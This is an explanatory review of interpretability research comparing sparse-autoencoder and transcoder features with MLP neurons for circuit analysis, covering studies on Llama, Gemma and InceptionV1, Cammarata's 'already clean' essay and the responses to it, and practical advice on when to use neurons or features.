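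## Comparing features with the model's own neurons

Feature dictionaries take a lot of computation to train, and they leave an error term that nobody can label. Neurons come free with the model and reproduce its MLPs exactly. Researchers accept the extra cost because they expect features to be better, but that could mean several things:

- Is a single feature easier to understand than a single neuron?
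- Are circuits made of features smaller or more faithful than circuits made of neurons?
- Do features show concepts that no single neuron represents?

A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, very narrow features may be easy to understand one at a time but make a circuit larger, because it takes several of them to cover one concept.

### The 2023 case for features

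Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared features with neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a transformer with one block and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. An annotator read text from different parts of each feature's or neuron's activation range and scored how confident, specific and consistent an explanation the text allowed. The researchers considered those scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant the annotator couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

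That is a large difference in readability, but the model was tiny. Llama 3.1 8B has almost 900 times as many neurons (458,752), so there is much less need for each one to have several meanings.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, instead used automatic ratings, which measure how well a written description predicts a unit's activations. Features scored higher than random directions, principal components and the model's own coordinates. However, the main comparison used residual stream coordinates, so it is weaker evidence about MLP neurons.

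Other evidence already indicated that neurons were hard to understand. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. By the end of 2023, it was reasonable to start with features. The newer results mostly challenge the assumption that neurons are also too polysemantic to use in circuits.

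### Neurons before and after the output projection

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier circuit comparisons used a poor baseline. An MLP multiplies its neuron activations by an output matrix, and earlier work compared features with the coordinates of the result instead of with the neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and writes along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so its output is (2, −2, 2, 2). A circuit needs one node to include this neuron but four to include the same effect as output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates.

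The researchers used the four subject-verb agreement patterns from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with 300 prompt pairs per pattern to find circuits and 40 to test them. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features from Llama Scope. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The apparent advantage of features therefore came from where the researchers measured the MLP and how they estimated effects.

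The SAE circuits even had an advantage, because they could include error nodes. If a feature circuit and a neuron circuit each have 200 nodes, but 20 of the feature circuit's nodes are error terms, the feature circuit is effectively larger.

The result still covers only a narrow task, in which every prompt followed one of four templates and the score compared two forms of one verb. The graphs contained only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working normally and could have supplied much of the computation. The connections between neurons are also harder to read than a short list of neurons. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

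In Gemma 2 2B, however, Li and Subramani found about ten times as many neurons as SAE features in the shared circuits. But they used residual-stream SAEs and kept the error terms fixed, so the features could draw on everything earlier blocks had written. So it seems that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, but may not always be.

### The Dallas circuit rebuilt from neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the best-known example of a feature circuit, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An automatic search found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the score. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Anthropic's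 researchers found with features.

Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 was important well beyond the Dallas question. Its automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. On 50 similar questions, scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role.

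The full circuit is less convincing because much of it depends on manual choices. Its 23 neurons are 9% of the 257 found, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some labels fit loosely, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also already knew which six groups to look for. The example shows that neurons can support an explanation originally found with features, but it doesn't show that someone who started with the neurons would have reached it.

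### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Circuits of neurons and circuits of features may be similar in size because many features are almost copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found many such near-copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

In the gated MLPs of these models, each neuron computes two values from the input, applies a non-linear function to one of them, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation. The function barely changes large positive values, so if the gate value is 3, a second value of 2 gives an activation of about 6, while a second value of −2 gives about −6. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Since the two cases occur on different inputs and can have different meanings, Shabalin and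 Piotrowski treat every neuron as two units.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the model. The usual cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the feature activity in early layers, but over half from the middle of the model onwards.

Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as others, so a small number of them can produce much of the activity. If 9% of features are active ten times as often as the rest, they produce

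0.09 × 10 / (0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 1) ≈ 50%

of all activations. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, neuron features make up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of activations. In the 27B model, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. The larger model has more neurons for a dictionary of the same width, which helps explain the increase.

The same pattern appears in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which has about 38%. In early layers, they make up no more than a third.

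An analyst could have used neurons alone to study how models track the position in a line of text or how they do addition. Anthropic's researchers had described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track line position. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them closely followed a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, other researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing the contributions of the corresponding transcoder features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

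### Features that change between training runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They considered a feature stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar input and output directions. The table shows how many features of each kind were stable, calculated from their counts for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Transcoder width | Stable neuron features | Stable other features |
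|---|---|---|
| 32k | 94% | 9% |
| 256k | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 91% | 1% |

The last column is low partly because a wide dictionary contains many features that are rarely or never active. But stable features also accounted for only 13.7% of all activations in the million-feature transcoder, so most of the features in a graph for one prompt might have no close match in another run. This is a problem for circuit analysis because an explanation that names a particular feature should still make sense after someone retrains the dictionary.

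The test may be too strict for groups of features. Two runs could split the same concept differently, as when "mathematics" splits into algebra and geometry, so that no feature from one run matches a feature from the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study this kind of partial agreement.

They also asked which features respond to the input as the original MLP does. The Jacobian of an MLP is a table showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. This suggests that the other features add little to the transcoder's approximation of how the MLP computes its output, though a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, much smaller than an ablation.

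Training with the same objective can produce very different dictionaries that are equally accurate. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at the directions of neurons instead of random ones, the share of features with at least a moderate match (above 0.5) to a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster.

### Predictions, reconstruction and readability

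To compare neurons and transcoders as replacements for an MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave a larger reconstruction error than always using the mean output. They then trained a single matrix to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, as measured by KL divergence, but the transcoder still reconstructed the MLP's output much better.

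The two results are compatible because some directions in the output have little effect on the next token, so a transcoder can reduce its error in those directions without improving the predictions. However, the matrix was trained explicitly for low KL divergence, which may give neurons an advantage over a transcoder trained only for reconstruction. The comparison would be fairer if both had the same final adjustment.

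Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons on a measure closer to circuit analysis. At 10 to 100 active units per token, their attribution graphs had higher replacement scores, meaning that more of the influence could be traced back to the prompt through features. TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

A unit's readability depends on how strongly it is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested automatically whether a judge could distinguish one unit's examples from those of other units. When the examples came only from the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, the scores for neurons fell noticeably more than those for features. This fits their finding that a neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches. The feature seems to be active in the clearer cases and inactive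 in many of the weaker, more mixed ones.

An analyst should therefore check how active a neuron is on the prompt being studied. If the neuron's strongest examples all involve Texas and have activations near 20, but its activation on the prompt is 3, "Texas" may be the wrong label. The poor scores for neurons in 2023 don't directly contradict the good scores in 2026, because Bricken and colleagues' annotator rated examples from across the activation range in 2023, while the good scores in 2026 were for examples at the top of the range.

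### Concepts that no single neuron shows

Features have the clearest advantage over neurons on two-word phrases, or bigrams. Shabalin and Piotrowski first looked for the best single unit on 113 classification tasks. Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight comparisons, and the tasks on which they did worse consistently involved bigrams. The researchers then tested 1,500 bigrams from web text.

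The neurons still scored high, with an average AUC of 0.988. This means that, on average, the chosen neuron has a 98.8% chance of being more active on a text that contains the bigram than on one that doesn't. But the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

A neuron can have a high AUC for a rare bigram even if it responds mostly to other texts. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains the bigram, and a neuron responds to 100 of the 10,000, including that one. The neuron separates the bigram from nearly all other texts, but 99% of the texts it responds to don't contain the bigram, so an analyst who looked only at the AUC would mislabel the neuron.

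Neurons may become better at this as models change. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, the best neuron's top example contained the bigram 20.1% of the time. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts may make neurons more useful for circuit analysis because these designs favour sparse activity.

Features can also combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, none of them specific to "red". The transcoder had cleaner features that combined two to four neurons, including some specific to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate some of the meanings mixed together in neurons, but they are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

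*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports a similar result in vision. It describes an early attempt to apply SAEs to InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had already studied neurons that detect curves at different angles. The SAEs found interpretable features that were not visible as neurons, including curve detectors that filled gaps between the known angles. They also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The paper gives examples without a systematic comparison, but it shows that readable neurons and useful SAE features can exist in the same model.

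### Transcoders are not SAEs

The results on neuron features mainly concern transcoders. Like a transcoder feature, a neuron connects an input direction to an output direction, which gives a natural way to match the two. An SAE for the residual stream has no single set of neurons to match its features against, because the residual stream combines the outputs of attention heads and MLPs from many blocks.

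In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski report similar patterns for SAEs on MLP outputs, but say they did not study these SAEs in detail. Their main results also exclude mixtures of experts and cross-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders they examined briefly, features that wrote more to later layers matched neurons less closely. The paper therefore does not show that all sparse features are copies of neurons.

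### The argument that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader case for neurons in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron for cats and cars as an example of polysemanticity. He now argues that researchers misread this kind of evidence, though he calls the essay informal and its central claim a working hypothesis.

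Cammarata believes that most neurons have one main function with related offshoots, which develop through a process he calls "recursive generalization". A neuron might start by detecting "iy", extend to "diy", and then respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a network would instead put unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. If he is right, an analyst should look for what the examples that activate a neuron have in common before splitting it into features.

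He now explains the cat and car neuron as responding to a V shape, as in a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

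A shared description is useful if it predicts something new. The pool table is evidence for the V-shape description because neither "cat" nor "car" would predict a response to it. But almost any group of examples has something in common, so a broad enough label can make a polysemantic neuron look simple. A fair test would be to fix the description first, then check it on images that have the shape but contain no cats or cars, and on images of cats and cars without the shape.

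Cammarata also attributes InceptionV1's unreadable final layer to its architecture. He reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. This would be a considerable result for vision models, but it might not hold for language models.

Even if every MLP neuron had one meaning, the residual stream would still need superposition to keep those meanings separate. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons that write into a stream of 2,304 dimensions, or 104 neurons per dimension, so their output directions must overlap. Single-meaning neurons would therefore remove one reason for training transcoders, but we would still need another way to find out what a vector in the residual stream contains. SAEs might help with that.

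### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

Reports of the essay compared three figures for how many neurons people can understand. Each comes from a different kind of count:

| Result | Model | Units counted | What a unit had to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half of the variance in its activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning |
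| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that 5,203 neurons passed. The test is demanding because an explanation must predict how active the neuron is. A neuron whose main meaning accounts for 40% of the variance would fail, although it could easily count in 2026 as having one main meaning.

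Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports the 70% figure, which Cammarata reached with the help of modern AI tools. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference from 1.7%. The difference is probably due to both better tools and an easier criterion. Applying the 2023 score to new explanations of the same 500 neurons would help separate the two effects.

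The 90% figure also uses a different model and counts poles, which appear to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron, like the two units in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison. If each pole has a 90% chance of having one main job, and the two are independent, both poles will have one main job in only 81% of neurons. In the preliminary audit, another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes these figures, also points out that the apparent rise from 1.7% to 90% is based on figures that aren't directly comparable.

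None of the three figures measures how well neurons explain a circuit. An analyst might understand 90% of a model's neurons and still find that the circuit for a particular answer depends on the other 10%, or on weak activations that a neuron's main label doesn't cover.

### Replies to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection is probably the most important one for circuit analysis, because a label that allows many offshoots of one meaning supports only weak predictions.

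Nanda also worries about incomplete explanations. In an example Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could help with a dangerous plan when both it and a neuron for socks are active. The example is fanciful, but in ordinary circuits too, knowing what two neurons usually respond to doesn't tell the analyst what a later layer does with the combination.

An MIT Technology Review article, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), reported two other replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because naming a neuron is much easier than explaining how it works with thousands of others.

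Several of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI staff, one of whom predicted that people may remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. These reactions deserve some caution because OpenAI had an interest in Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire in recent months about an acquisition or partnership. There is no sign that the talks influenced what individual employees wrote.

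Cammarata has promised a companion paper with the technical details. The essay is a good reason to examine neurons more carefully, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give some independent support. But they found that neurons become harder to interpret at weaker activations, so their work doesn't support the stronger claim that neurons are already clean throughout their activation range.

### Raw dimensions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

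Another way to compare features with neurons is to take a known step in a computation and test which units store it. In an addition problem, the step might be whether the last digits produce a carry. A method selects the part of a hidden vector that should hold this information, copies that part from one prompt to another, and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Mueller and colleagues (2025) included this comparison in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

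Suppose the model is adding 23 + 14, which has no carry, and the method copies the carry information from 27 + 15 into this sum. If the method has found the right part of the vector, the model should answer 47 instead of 37. If the answer becomes 42, the patch has copied the result of the other sum.

On the benchmark, SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden vector at locating a variable that the analyst can already define. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains its own directions on examples of that variable. The benchmark therefore gives little support for using SAEs for this task. It doesn't test how well SAEs suggest concepts the analyst hasn't thought of, which is one of the main reasons to use them.

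The raw dimensions in this test are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, so they are not neurons as defined here. That makes the result more surprising, because there is no special reason to expect these coordinates to be meaningful. But a method can select many of them together, and a group can store a variable even if no single coordinate is interpretable.

### Models trained with sparse weights

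Researchers can train a model to have readable parts instead of looking for them in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing almost all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are far fewer paths to trace.

They trained small models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one circuit, a neuron detects any quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for one type of mark and a negative activation for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit is small enough to check by hand and needs no feature dictionary. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary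 models with a similar training loss.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they could not keep larger models equally interpretable. They tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the results were preliminary. Sparse training is not yet a practical alternative for an analyst who wants to explain Gemma or Llama, but it does show that how hard neurons are to read depends partly on the training method.

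### When to run neurons, features or both

Neurons are a sensible starting point for a circuit in the MLPs of a modern model. They need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and provide a baseline for judging what a dictionary adds. The analyst should measure their activations before the output projection, separate positive from negative activations, and use RelP or another method that handles saturation.

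| What the analyst wants to explain | Start with | Add the other when |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in middle and late layers | Neurons | The important neurons have mixed meanings at the activations seen on the prompt |
| MLPs in early layers | Both | |
| A rare phrase or another narrow concept | Transcoder features | A feature closely matches a neuron |
| The contents of the residual stream or an attention output | SAE features | The analyst needs to know which MLP neurons wrote them |
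| A step the analyst can already define | Directions trained for that step | The analyst wants to know which concepts or neurons make up the step |

An analyst who finds both a neuron circuit and a feature circuit should compare them with the same ablation and prompts, at the same level of faithfulness. The comparison should also count error terms separately. For example, 200 neurons might reach a faithfulness of 0.8, while 60 features reach it only with error terms included and fall to 0.5 without them. The feature circuit is smaller, but its features explain less of the model's behaviour.

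The analyst next compares each important transcoder feature with its closest neuron. If the input and output directions both have a similarity above 0.7, the analyst can usually put the neuron in the circuit instead, which avoids depending on a particular dictionary. A feature with no close match may still be useful, but it needs more evidence. The analyst should look for it in a second training run, then test whether changing it has an effect that changing the nearest neurons doesn't reproduce.
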